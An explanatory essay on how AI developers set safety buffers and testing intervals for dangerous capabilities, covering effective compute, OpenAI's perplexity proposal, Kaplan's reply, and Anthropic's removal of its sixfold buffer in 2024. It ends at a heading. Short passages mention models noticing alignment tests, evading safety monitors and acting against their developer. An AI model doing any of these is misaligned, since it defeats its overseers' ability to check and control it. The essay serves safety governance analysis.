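Effective compute corrects for this by counting the training computation an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. If a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations with a new method that needs a quarter of the computation the old one did, the effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic once used multiples of this quantity to decide when to repeat its dangerous-capability evaluations.

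Effective compute is measured on a ratio scale, but its value depends on what counts as "the same performance". Suppose the new method is four times as efficient on mathematics questions and twice as efficient on biology questions. The effective compute is then 8 × 10²⁵ operations by the mathematics test and 4 × 10²⁵ by the biology test. The developer has to choose a test, so effective compute has the faults of whichever other measure it relies on.

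Effective compute also misses ability that comes from other sources. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws being prepared in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were mostly based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were by then turning to reasoning at the time of use, which can raise performance without more pretraining. Effective compute measures an input, so it tracks danger even less directly than the index does.

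### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that proposed a different unit. Pachocki (2026) argued that most of the techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. He wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model compresses data, and to use it in shared safety standards.

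A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because predictable text takes less space to store. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The pretraining loss *L* is the average loss per token over a long text that the model didn't see in training, and perplexity is e^*L*. Lower values of both mean better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

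According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019 and has measured it on its own internal code from GPT-3.5 onward. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1.

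Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expected current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models get better at noticing tests. He therefore proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

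The limit would work as a safety margin, with the distance measured in loss. Loss has a natural zero, at perfect prediction, and is a ratio scale for prediction. But nobody has shown how much ability a fall of 0.01 adds, or that it adds the same amount at every level of loss. Predicting which capabilities will appear at which loss would require a validated capability model. Pachocki wrote of the capabilities he expected in the next window, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody on Earth had made such predictions.

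The speed of approach is also uncertain. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had little unseen text to measure on and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubted this.

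On the day of the proposal, Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose that one company divides a passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.76 per token, while another divides it into 325 tokens and has a loss of 0.60. The second company's loss per token is lower, but its total loss on the passage is 195 against the first company's 190, so it predicts the passage slightly worse. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. The example supports them, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the problem.

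O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, observed that perplexity depends on the test data as well as on how the data is divided into tokens. Differences in the data are harder to remove. Each company measures perplexity on its own private code, and some code is more predictable than other code. A shared test text would solve this only if no company had trained on it, so an outside body would probably have to keep it secret.

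A developer might also game the measure. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to make perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics would be easier to game, though deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. They agreed that a limit on pretraining does not restrict later training.

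### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the loss curve of Anthropic's models and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A large part of modern training is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards a model for good results on problems such as coding and science, and pretraining loss does not depend on that stage.

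Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. That version relies mostly on private benchmarks, and the reference note *Epoch AI* warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Epoch's public scores show the same pattern, however, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

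| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Index, Anthropic's version | Index, Epoch's public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | about 129 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

At 14 points a year, the public gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 15 months of progress, with essentially no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored lower than o1 and o3, so a limit on loss alone could have stopped it while allowing the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

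Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. A safety margin based on the inability argument needs an upper bound, because the argument requires evidence that a model can do no more than a certain amount. A model with high loss may still gain a good deal of ability from later training. Kaplan also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

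The strength of the objection depends on the period. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the public index rose from 126 to 153. Loss would have been nearly useless as a measure of distance over those years. But it began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Pachocki's claim is about the surprising capabilities he expects from further progress of this kind. His proposal also allows for "other measurements", which could include a limit on what a model can do after all its training. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone but weaker evidence against using it as one of several limits.

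According to Faisal, Kaplan wanted three measures instead of one: a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch index; direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies to check the numbers. The Rupture Brief noted that neither Pachocki's essay nor one that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November mentions such outside checks. In an interview that appeared on 7 December, Pachocki still said that companies "must establish a stopping point".

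Two of Kaplan's three measures are more directly related to danger than loss or the index, because people fear models that evade their monitors or rapidly improve their successors. Neither measure is yet a unit in the engineer's sense. A test of evasion gives a success rate, but a rise from 2% to 4% doesn't show how much closer a model has come to the level of concern. An estimate of research speed-up has a natural scale, in which 2 means twice as fast, but someone still has to decide which multiple is dangerous.

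## Buffers measured in effective compute

In September 2023, Anthropic used effective compute, despite its faults as a unit, to quantify the safety margin in the first version of its scaling policy. The margin was a buffer of effective compute or calendar time between the capability threshold and a warning line, which is a test result chosen to trigger action before a model reaches that threshold.

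### The scheme of September 2023

Anthropic wanted to avoid training a dangerous model by accident. Developers train models in a few discrete sizes, and a serious test can take a long time because testers may have to fine-tune the model first, so a model could exceed the level of concern between rounds of tests.

To prevent this, Anthropic planned to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because fine-tuning methods and tools improve even when nobody is training a new model. It aimed to design the tests so that a model that only just triggered them should still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern.

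If a model triggered the tests and the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and work out how close the model was. If the tests had been too cautious and the model was more than 6x away, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume. If the model was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already gone past, staff would lock down access to the weights at once, and senior people including the chief executive would consider deleting them.

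The buffer also had a use after release. If Anthropic found that its testers had underestimated the capabilities of a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. It expected the buffer would usually make full withdrawal unnecessary.

### Why six had to exceed four

Suppose the level of concern is at 600 units of effective compute, so a 6x buffer puts the warning line at 100. The worst case is a model that Anthropic tests at 99 units. The model doesn't trigger the tests, training continues, and the next round comes at 396 units. This time the model does trigger them, and it is still about 1.5x short of the level of concern (600 divided by 396).

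With a 4x buffer, the warning line would be at 150. A model tested at 149 would have its next test at 596, with almost no margin left. With a 3x buffer, the line would be at 200, and a model tested at 199 would reach 796 before its next test.

If the buffer is *b* and the interval between tests is *k*, the distance left when the tests first trigger, called the slack, is between *b*/*k* and *b*. In Anthropic's scheme the slack was between 1.5x and 6x, with a midpoint of 3x on a log scale. Anthropic needed some slack even in the worst case because it wanted to keep training while its testers worked.

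### How long the buffer lasts

In later versions of the policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35x a year between 2018 and May 2024. The figure is a product of three others: 4.2x a year from more training computation, 2.8x from better algorithms, and an informal estimate of 3x from post-training enhancements. At that rate, a multiple *m* lasts

12 × ln *m* / ln 35 months.

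The 6x buffer was therefore equal to about six months of progress, the 4x interval to a little under five months, and the worst-case slack of 1.5x to about six weeks. Six weeks is not long, since Anthropic hoped in its 2024 revision to finish a full round of tests and decide what to do within about a month. A developer that kept improving its model at the average rate would increase its effective compute 1.3x in that month and have about eleven days of slack left.

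If growth were perfectly steady, the worst case would never arise, because the three-month clock would run out before effective compute had risen 4x. Three months of growth is only 2.4x, which leaves a slack of 2.5x, or another three months. The worst case matters when effective compute rises quickly, as it does inside one large training run, and there the yearly average is a poor guide. A run that uses its computers at a constant rate multiplies its total computation by 1.5 in half the time it has already taken. Sixty days into such a run, a slack of 1.5x would last another thirty days. (This assumes that ability keeps pace with computation during a run, and Anthropic warned that it may not.)

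### What counts as effective compute

Post-training enhancements use up more or less of the buffer depending on whether effective compute already includes them. Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute was roughly the computation needed to train the model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. A better fine-tuning method therefore counted as more effective compute, and the 4x interval already covered it. On paper, 1.5x of slack remained in the worst case after counting all such improvements.

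Effective compute was harder to measure. The 2023 policy suggested tracking it through capabilities, such as a model's loss on a test set. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, and it barely differed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the far more capable o3. A developer who tracked only the loss would have recorded almost no rise in effective compute, so the three-month limit would have triggered testing but the 4x rule would not.

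In October 2024, Anthropic narrowed its definition of effective compute to a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks, such as coding and science. A 4x increase meant an improvement as large as the baseline model would get from four times the training compute. Anthropic counted fine-tuning and other elicitation separately, in calendar time, because it had no good way to measure their effect. It kept the 4x trigger but extended the time trigger from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness.

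Post-training gains now come on top of the 4x. At 3x a year, they add 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. With tests three months apart, a model's effective compute could therefore grow 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3x, between tests, which a 6x buffer would just cover, with about two weeks to spare. With tests six months apart, it could grow 4 × 1.7, or about 6.9x, and pass the level of concern before the next test. Even steady growth of 35x a year would use up almost all of a 6x buffer, since it comes to 5.9x in six months.

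The old buffer was too small for the new schedule. This never became a problem in practice because Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in the same revision, saying the science could not yet support a precise one. However, the policy still used "effective compute" in two senses. The 35x estimate includes post-training gains, which the new definition leaves out, so using the 35x rate to convert the 4x interval into time mixes the two definitions. Without the post-training share, the rate is about 12x a year, and a 4x rise takes nearly seven months instead of five.

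### Intervals at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter testing interval and relied on forecasts instead of a stated buffer. OpenAI planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute rose by more than 2x or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It would restrict a model if the model had reached a given level of risk or if staff forecast that it would. In one of the framework's examples, a new prompting technique leads staff to predict a "critical" level of cyber risk within six months. Combining OpenAI's 2x interval with Anthropic's 6x buffer would have left a worst-case slack of 3x, or nearly four months if effective compute grew 35x a year.

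Google chose a longer interval in May 2024. It aimed to test after every 6x rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also wanted tests that a model would pass before it came within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level, so the buffer was exactly as long as the interval. That works if testing takes no time and the estimate of 6x is exact. But Google counted fine-tuning separately from effective compute. If both advanced by almost a full interval between tests, and fine-tuning adds the equivalent of about 3x effective compute a year, as Anthropic estimated, the model would advance by about 7.9x, which is more than the 6x buffer.

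| First framework | Tests repeated after | Buffer | Worst-case slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x, or three months | 6x | 1.5x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | none stated | not defined |
| Google, May 2024 | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning | none |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, describes the practice more generally. A developer picks a buffer, measured in effective compute or months, then looks for a pass mark on its tests that indicates the model is that far from the threshold. The paper lists three reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold: thresholds are abstract, testers can't ethically or affordably run the dangerous task from start to finish, and nobody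 can test all the time. The buffer addresses only the last of these, although the other two affect where the pass mark should go.

Google no longer publishes a multiple. Under its April 2026 framework, it sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and does so again for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. It may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate, but it doesn't give the buffer's size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier version of the framework, which had much the same wording, at 10% for evaluation frequency because Google had not explained what the buffer was or what determined how often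 it tested.

That score seems harsh, since a fixed number would have been no better supported. But if the buffer had been stated, an outsider could at least have compared it with the interval and seen, for example, that a 6x buffer with a 6x interval leaves no margin.

OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025. The current one calls for automated tests of every new model it covers, so testing is tied more to new models than to a multiple of compute. OpenAI also uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does depend on compute thresholds, but these come from the law and do not measure how far a model is from being dangerous.

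### Whether danger rises smoothly with compute

A buffer of 6x is useful only if a model with one-sixth of the effective compute needed for a dangerous ability does noticeably worse on the tests than a model that has the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides this into two assumptions. The dangerous ability must have precursors, which are simpler abilities that testers can measure, and testers must detect them before the dangerous ability emerges.

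They described two ways this could fail. The gap between the precursor ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than the developer thinks, so the model develops both between tests. Testing more often would help with that. Or the two abilities may appear together, perhaps because both depend on some third ability, in which case there is no warning period however often the developer tests.

A test's pass mark may be only loosely tied to the buffer it is meant to implement, as in Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomy. The draft version had five computer tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the warning if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic wrote that it chose "a conservative 50% threshold" to implement the buffer, but it offered no calculation to show that a model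 at 50% is 6x from the level of concern rather than 2x or 20x. That calculation would require a curve relating effective compute to the dangerous ability, which amounts to a validated capability model.

Shah and colleagues defend a weaker assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They expect general capabilities to rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps, but they don't assume the same about calendar time. In their view, occasional surprises are tolerable if they are moderate, rare and limited to a narrow skill, because a model that suddenly improves at one step of a complicated plan will probably get stuck on another. They add that less predictable progress requires wider margins, up to the point where adequate protection becomes impractical.

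The evidence Shah and colleagues cite is mostly reassuring about average performance. Owen found that scores on broad benchmarks could be extrapolated through a tenfold increase in compute with an error of up to 20 percentage points. Another study found that a single factor underlying benchmark scores rose smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute. Individual tasks are less predictable. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which appear in larger models but can't be predicted from the trend in smaller ones. Shah and colleagues searched this literature and found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. They describe two, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a deliberately awkward reasoning task. In both, training compute had risen about tenfold or more.

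Tenfold is a large gap between tests. Someone testing every 4x would have had at least one result in between, and might have seen a gradual climb. But if an ability can go from nothing to reliable within 10x, a test of that ability might well show nothing when the model is 6x away, which makes a 6x buffer less reassuring.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most reported jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. The score rises sharply even though the skill at each step rises gradually. Partial credit for each step would make the trend smooth and easier to forecast.

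This is good advice for designing warning tests, but it is only partly reassuring about danger. Making a weapon also takes many steps, and a mistake in one of them may ruin the attempt. The all-or-nothing score may then describe the risk better, even if the smooth score is more useful for prediction. A developer who measures the steps still has to estimate the per-step skill at which the whole task begins to succeed, and in this example a small error in that estimate makes a large difference.

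Barnett and Thiergart point out that a sudden jump in capability matters less for misuse, because thorough tests after training could still detect the new ability before release, provided nobody steals the weights first. If the danger is that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, training it and using it inside the company may already be harmful, so a warning after the jump is too late.

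### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, its models up to Opus 4.6 had followed a straight line that rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's best score had therefore risen in two months by about as much as the trend predicted for seven.

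A 6x buffer covers six months of growth at the old estimate of 35x a year. If a dangerous ability had risen in step with the index, and Opus 4.6 had been just short of the warning line, Mythos Preview would have been past the level of concern. But seven months at 35x a year is about 8x, so a developer who tested every 4x during training should have had at least one warning along the way.

It is unclear whether this counts as a jump under the continuity assumption. The trend is plotted against dates, so if Anthropic put much more computation or research into Mythos Preview than into its predecessors, ability may still have risen smoothly with those inputs. Anthropic credited human research for the gain but gave few details. Claude Opus 4.7, released days later, was only about one point above the old line, which makes Mythos Preview look more like an outlier than the start of a new trend. The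 estimated speedup also depended heavily on where the trend was assumed to break. Progress was estimated to be 1.9 times as fast after a break at Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times as fast after a break at Opus 4.6.

### Progress at twice the speed

Even if Mythos Preview was an outlier, progress might still speed up and stay fast, for example because AI takes over more of the research. A developer setting a buffer has to plan for that possibility. Suppose progress settled at twice its old speed.

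A doubling of speed halves any buffer counted in months. The table below applies that doubling to the 35x estimate. The result is only illustrative because the estimate stops in May 2024 and the doubling is an assumption.

| | At 35x a year | At twice that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6x buffer lasts | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4x interval lasts | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.5x slack lasts | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
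| Growth during one month of testing | 1.3x | 1.8x |

The last two rows are the most problematic for the original scheme. At the faster pace, a model that kept training during a month of tests would use up all the worst-case slack before the tests ended.

If effective compute starts growing twice as fast, a rule that requires tests at every 4x increase automatically calls for them twice as often, while a fixed six-month interval lets through what used to be a year's progress. But the buffer must also give the developer enough calendar time to build safeguards. To keep six months of warning at the faster rate, it would have to grow from 6x to 36x, since multiples compound. The tests would then have to raise alarms for much weaker models, and more of those alarms would be false.

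The developer could avoid some of this if AI also speeds up safety work, and Shah and colleagues expect to need that help in a period of acceleration. If preparing safeguards also took half as long, the developer could do six months of preparation in three, and a 6x buffer would be as good as before. But some of the preparation is unlikely to speed up that much. For example, a laboratory trial that measures how much a model helps novices can go only as fast as the novices work.

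## Why Anthropic removed its sixfold buffer in 2024

Anthropic kept its 6x buffer for nearly thirteen months. On 15 October 2024 it adopted a second version of its scaling policy, which required staff to show that a model was "sufficiently far" below a capability threshold but gave no figure for that distance. The company also published a review of its first year under the policy, admitting that it had not fully followed the old rules, including the buffer rule.

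### What changed

Anthropic loosened or replaced most of the specific testing rules of 2023.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to keep from the level of concern | 6x effective compute | "sufficiently far", with no figure |
| Allowance for better elicitation | post-training work costing up to 1% of training | whatever a realistic attacker could do |
| Time that triggers new tests | three months | six months |
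| Rise in effective compute that triggers new tests | 4x | 4x, without post-training gains |
| Pass marks | one published, for autonomy | none fixed in advance |

Under the 2023 policy, a model counted as dangerous if it already had a dangerous ability, or could gain one through post-training work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For example, if a model cost $100 million to train, the developer had to allow for abilities that someone could add for less than $1 million. This allowance grew with the developer's training budget, even though a thief's budget would not depend on it. Basing the allowance on a realistic attacker's effort is more sensible, but it requires estimating what that attacker could afford.

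One advantage of the 1% rule was that it drew a line, however arbitrary, between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and simply training the model to have it. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) acknowledged that there is no clear distinction between the two.

The 2023 policy had fewer fixed tests than the word "prespecified" suggests. Anthropic called its five autonomy tasks placeholders, and for biological and cyber misuse it described only how it would develop tests. But the policy did include the autonomy tasks and their pass mark, and the board had to approve any change to the policy. In 2024 the company argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or trigger well before a model is dangerous, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them all beforehand.

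Anthropic explained the removal in the policy's change log. It still hoped to predict how large a buffer it needed, but said "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to do so with confidence. It also said that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. In May, it had hoped to eventually predict precisely how much more capable its next model would be in a given domain.

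In the same reflections, Anthropic explained that it had tried to specify in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, because clear commitments help a company resist commercial pressure to relax its standards. It accepted that this might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". Five months later, it gave up much of that protection against commercial pressure so that it could judge each model better.

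### What the compliance review found

Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first policy:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required it to do.
- Some of its tests left out basic elicitation techniques.
- It had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain, which it did not name, to establish the 6x buffer.

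It concluded that all four posed minimal risk and that the policy needed more flexibility, along with better tracking of compliance.

The fourth shortfall was the most serious for the idea of a buffer, because Anthropic had no technique for predicting the buffer with confidence, and working harder or more punctually would not have fixed this. It considered the risk minimal "at present", while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might later need quantitative predictions.

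This reasoning is sound when a model is far from the threshold. If the model fails nearly every relevant test and abilities grow smoothly, it hardly matters whether the true distance is 10x or 50x. A distance of 3x matters a great deal, because Anthropic was testing every 4x and a model could cross the threshold between tests. So the company could do without a numerical buffer while its models were weak, but would need one later, and the 2024 policy doesn't specify when. In 2023 it had expected to become stricter as models became more dangerous, perhaps by testing every 2x or keeping a more conservative buffer.

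The assumption of smooth growth was also weaker than the review implied. In May, Anthropic had written that each new generation of models has emergent capabilities, which make future models' properties unusually hard to anticipate. Average performance may still rise smoothly, but a buffer has to protect against particular dangerous skills.

Anthropic's main announcement of the new policy, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, left out the problem with the buffer. It gave the other three shortfalls as examples and said that the company's methods had still shown its models to be "sufficiently far from the thresholds". Anthropic disclosed only on a separate page of updates that the tests in one domain had not been built to measure the promised distance.

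### The new procedure

The new process starts with a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that was fully tested. The 4x and six-month triggers define that phrase. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, can also order full tests at any time.

In a full assessment, staff must do four things:

- Map the threats. They identify who might cause harm, by what route, and which missing ability in the model currently stops them. They must also argue that they have not overlooked a substantial threat.
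- Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a poor result comes from the model and not from a badly designed test.
- Try to elicit the abilities, using versions of the model without safety training and the resources that a realistic attacker would have.
- Forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation will raise the results before the next full round.

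The forecast partly replaces the old buffer and is meant to show whether a model that is safe today will still be safe at the next test. Anthropic also asked staff to include "headroom" in case someone steals a model or fine-tunes it in the months after testing, though it conceded that these effects are very difficult to estimate. The aim is to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques that a moderately well-funded group could use.

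Staff then write a capability report that argues that the model is far enough from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument succeeds. If they decide to release the model, they send the report and any feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic announced at the same time that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, would take over as Responsible Scaling Officer.

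If Anthropic cannot make a convincing case that a model is below the threshold, it must apply the stronger safeguards as though the model had crossed it, and check that the model doesn't need stronger ones still. The company expected that it might have to do this well before a model was demonstrably close to danger, perhaps for a substantial period. The 2023 policy was also cautious, since a warning result was enough to stop training, but a model that did not trigger the tests could continue even if the tests were poor. Under the new rule, poor tests should count against the model, because staff cannot use them to make a convincing case.

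Two small rules in the new policy still set limits in effective compute. If a model is only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards are ready. And once one model needs stronger security, Anthropic must pause training on any other model that reaches 1x that model's effective compute, unless the security is in place. The second rule has no margin, but it is much easier to apply than the old buffer because the company only has to compare two of its own models, without knowing where the danger begins.

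### Critics and staff

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman accepted that it is hard to specify safeguards, and ways to verify them, in advance. But he thought the policy now failed the "LeCun test", meaning it would not work if a company that doubted the danger adopted it. The test is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI. General rules depend a good deal on who applies them, and here the process came to little more than a decision by two executives. Stein-Perlman wanted strong auditing by outsiders.

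An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that no outside body could yet perform such an audit. A METR employee partly disagreed, saying METR couldn't promise to test every company's models at short notice, but thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity.

Stein-Perlman also noticed that the policy called for "routine" quick checks without specifying how often. If the company checked a model after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, the model could go more than six months without full tests. Another commenter defended the change, arguing that the old rule had set a deadline for finishing tests, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take. The commenter added that this had presumably caused the three-day delay. Both agreed that Anthropic surely intended a six-month limit.

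They disagreed more sharply about elicitation. Stein-Perlman did not believe the company's claim that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and quoted Anthropic's own report on Claude 3 Opus, whose testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team then qualified the claim, saying that under-elicitation had been significant but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken it across. Stein-Perlman already agreed with that last point. The defence is plausible, but it depends on knowing that the distance was large, and in at least one domain Anthropic had only rough predictions.

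SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that the company had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions and was in effect asking the public to trust it. His main example was autonomy, where a model in 2023 reached the next safety level if it passed half of a set of tasks, but in 2024 had to be able to replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or speed up AI progress to a roughly 1,000x increase in effective compute in a year.

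Stein-Perlman agreed that the new policy was vaguer and that this threshold was much higher, but he doubted that the old definitions had ever been precise. The 1,000x threshold is at least quantitative, though not very practical. He pointed out that effective compute has to be inferred from noisy benchmarks, and that by the time anyone observes a 1,000x rise over the past year, the current rate will be higher still.

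Anthropic kept the old autonomy test as a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. It had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require the next level of safeguards. The test was now below the threshold only because the company had raised the threshold, and nobody estimated the size of the gap.

### Whether outsiders lost anything

There is a strong case that the 6x figure never meant much, because even people who followed the policy closely disagreed about where the buffer lay. In May 2024, a reader guessed in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that the company's "yellow line" tests were supposed to trigger at least 6x below its "red line" capabilities. Another participant in the discussion put the 6x between the red lines and the actual danger.

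The wording of the 2023 policy encouraged this confusion. The 50% pass mark for autonomy was supposed to implement the buffer, but the policy also used it to define the dangerous level. It is hard to see how one score could be both the dangerous level and a point 6x below it.

Five tasks were also too few for a reliable warning. A model that could pass 60% of all tasks of this kind would be above the 50% line, but if Anthropic picked five such tasks at random, the model would pass two or fewer, and so trigger no warning, about 32% of the time. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post made the same point less formally. After the exchange, Stein-Perlman withdrew an accusation that the company had misdescribed its threshold as a mere warning line.

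Anthropic could not measure the buffer with confidence, so it would have had to rely on its own judgment anyway when applying the rule that let it resume training if a triggered test proved too cautious. On this evidence, removing the figure was more honest than keeping it, because readers would otherwise have gone on believing that the company could measure the buffer.

The sixfold figure was useful even though nobody could measure it. Anthropic's review found a fault with the buffer because the policy gave staff a specific promise to check their tests against. Nobody can find the same fault with "sufficiently far", because a report can satisfy that wording without estimating the distance. Anthropic did promise a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. A reviewer could confirm that staff had written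 a capability report and sent it to the right people, and still not know whether the model was close to the threshold.

The loss of fixed pass marks seems more serious than the loss of the sixfold buffer. A company can set a pass mark as a judgment, without a theory of how far a model is from a dangerous capability, and publish it before testing so that outsiders can see whether the model exceeded it. Anthropic kept a weaker commitment. It planned to publish updates at least every six to twelve months describing, "where possible", the results it thought would show that a model needed stronger protection. If Anthropic had made this a requirement, outsiders would have kept most of their ability to check its decisions.

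Anthropic could have changed a requirement too. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an employee wrote in a personal capacity about the 2026 rewrite, points out that the company could always revise the policy. But if a company raises a published threshold just after a model exceeds it, outsiders can see the change and ask why. They probably can't see it when the company instead becomes easier to persuade that a model is far enough away.

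The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In July 2025 Semafor reported on newer ratings from SaferAI, whose chief executive, Siméon Campos, said that many companies' plans were still far from what experts consider adequate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them also at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, with about a third of the available marks. The researchers found that discretionary language limits what outsiders can verify, and noted that new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account.

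## Warning lines set below the level of concern

A developer that can't measure a buffer can still pick a test score in advance and promise to act when a model reaches it. The score is a warning line if the developer expects a model to reach it before the capability threshold, which is described in words rather than as a test result. A model that crosses the line may be harmless, but the developer should still respond with more thorough tests or stronger safeguards. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 after clear gains on stand-in weapons tasks.

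### False alarms and missed dangers

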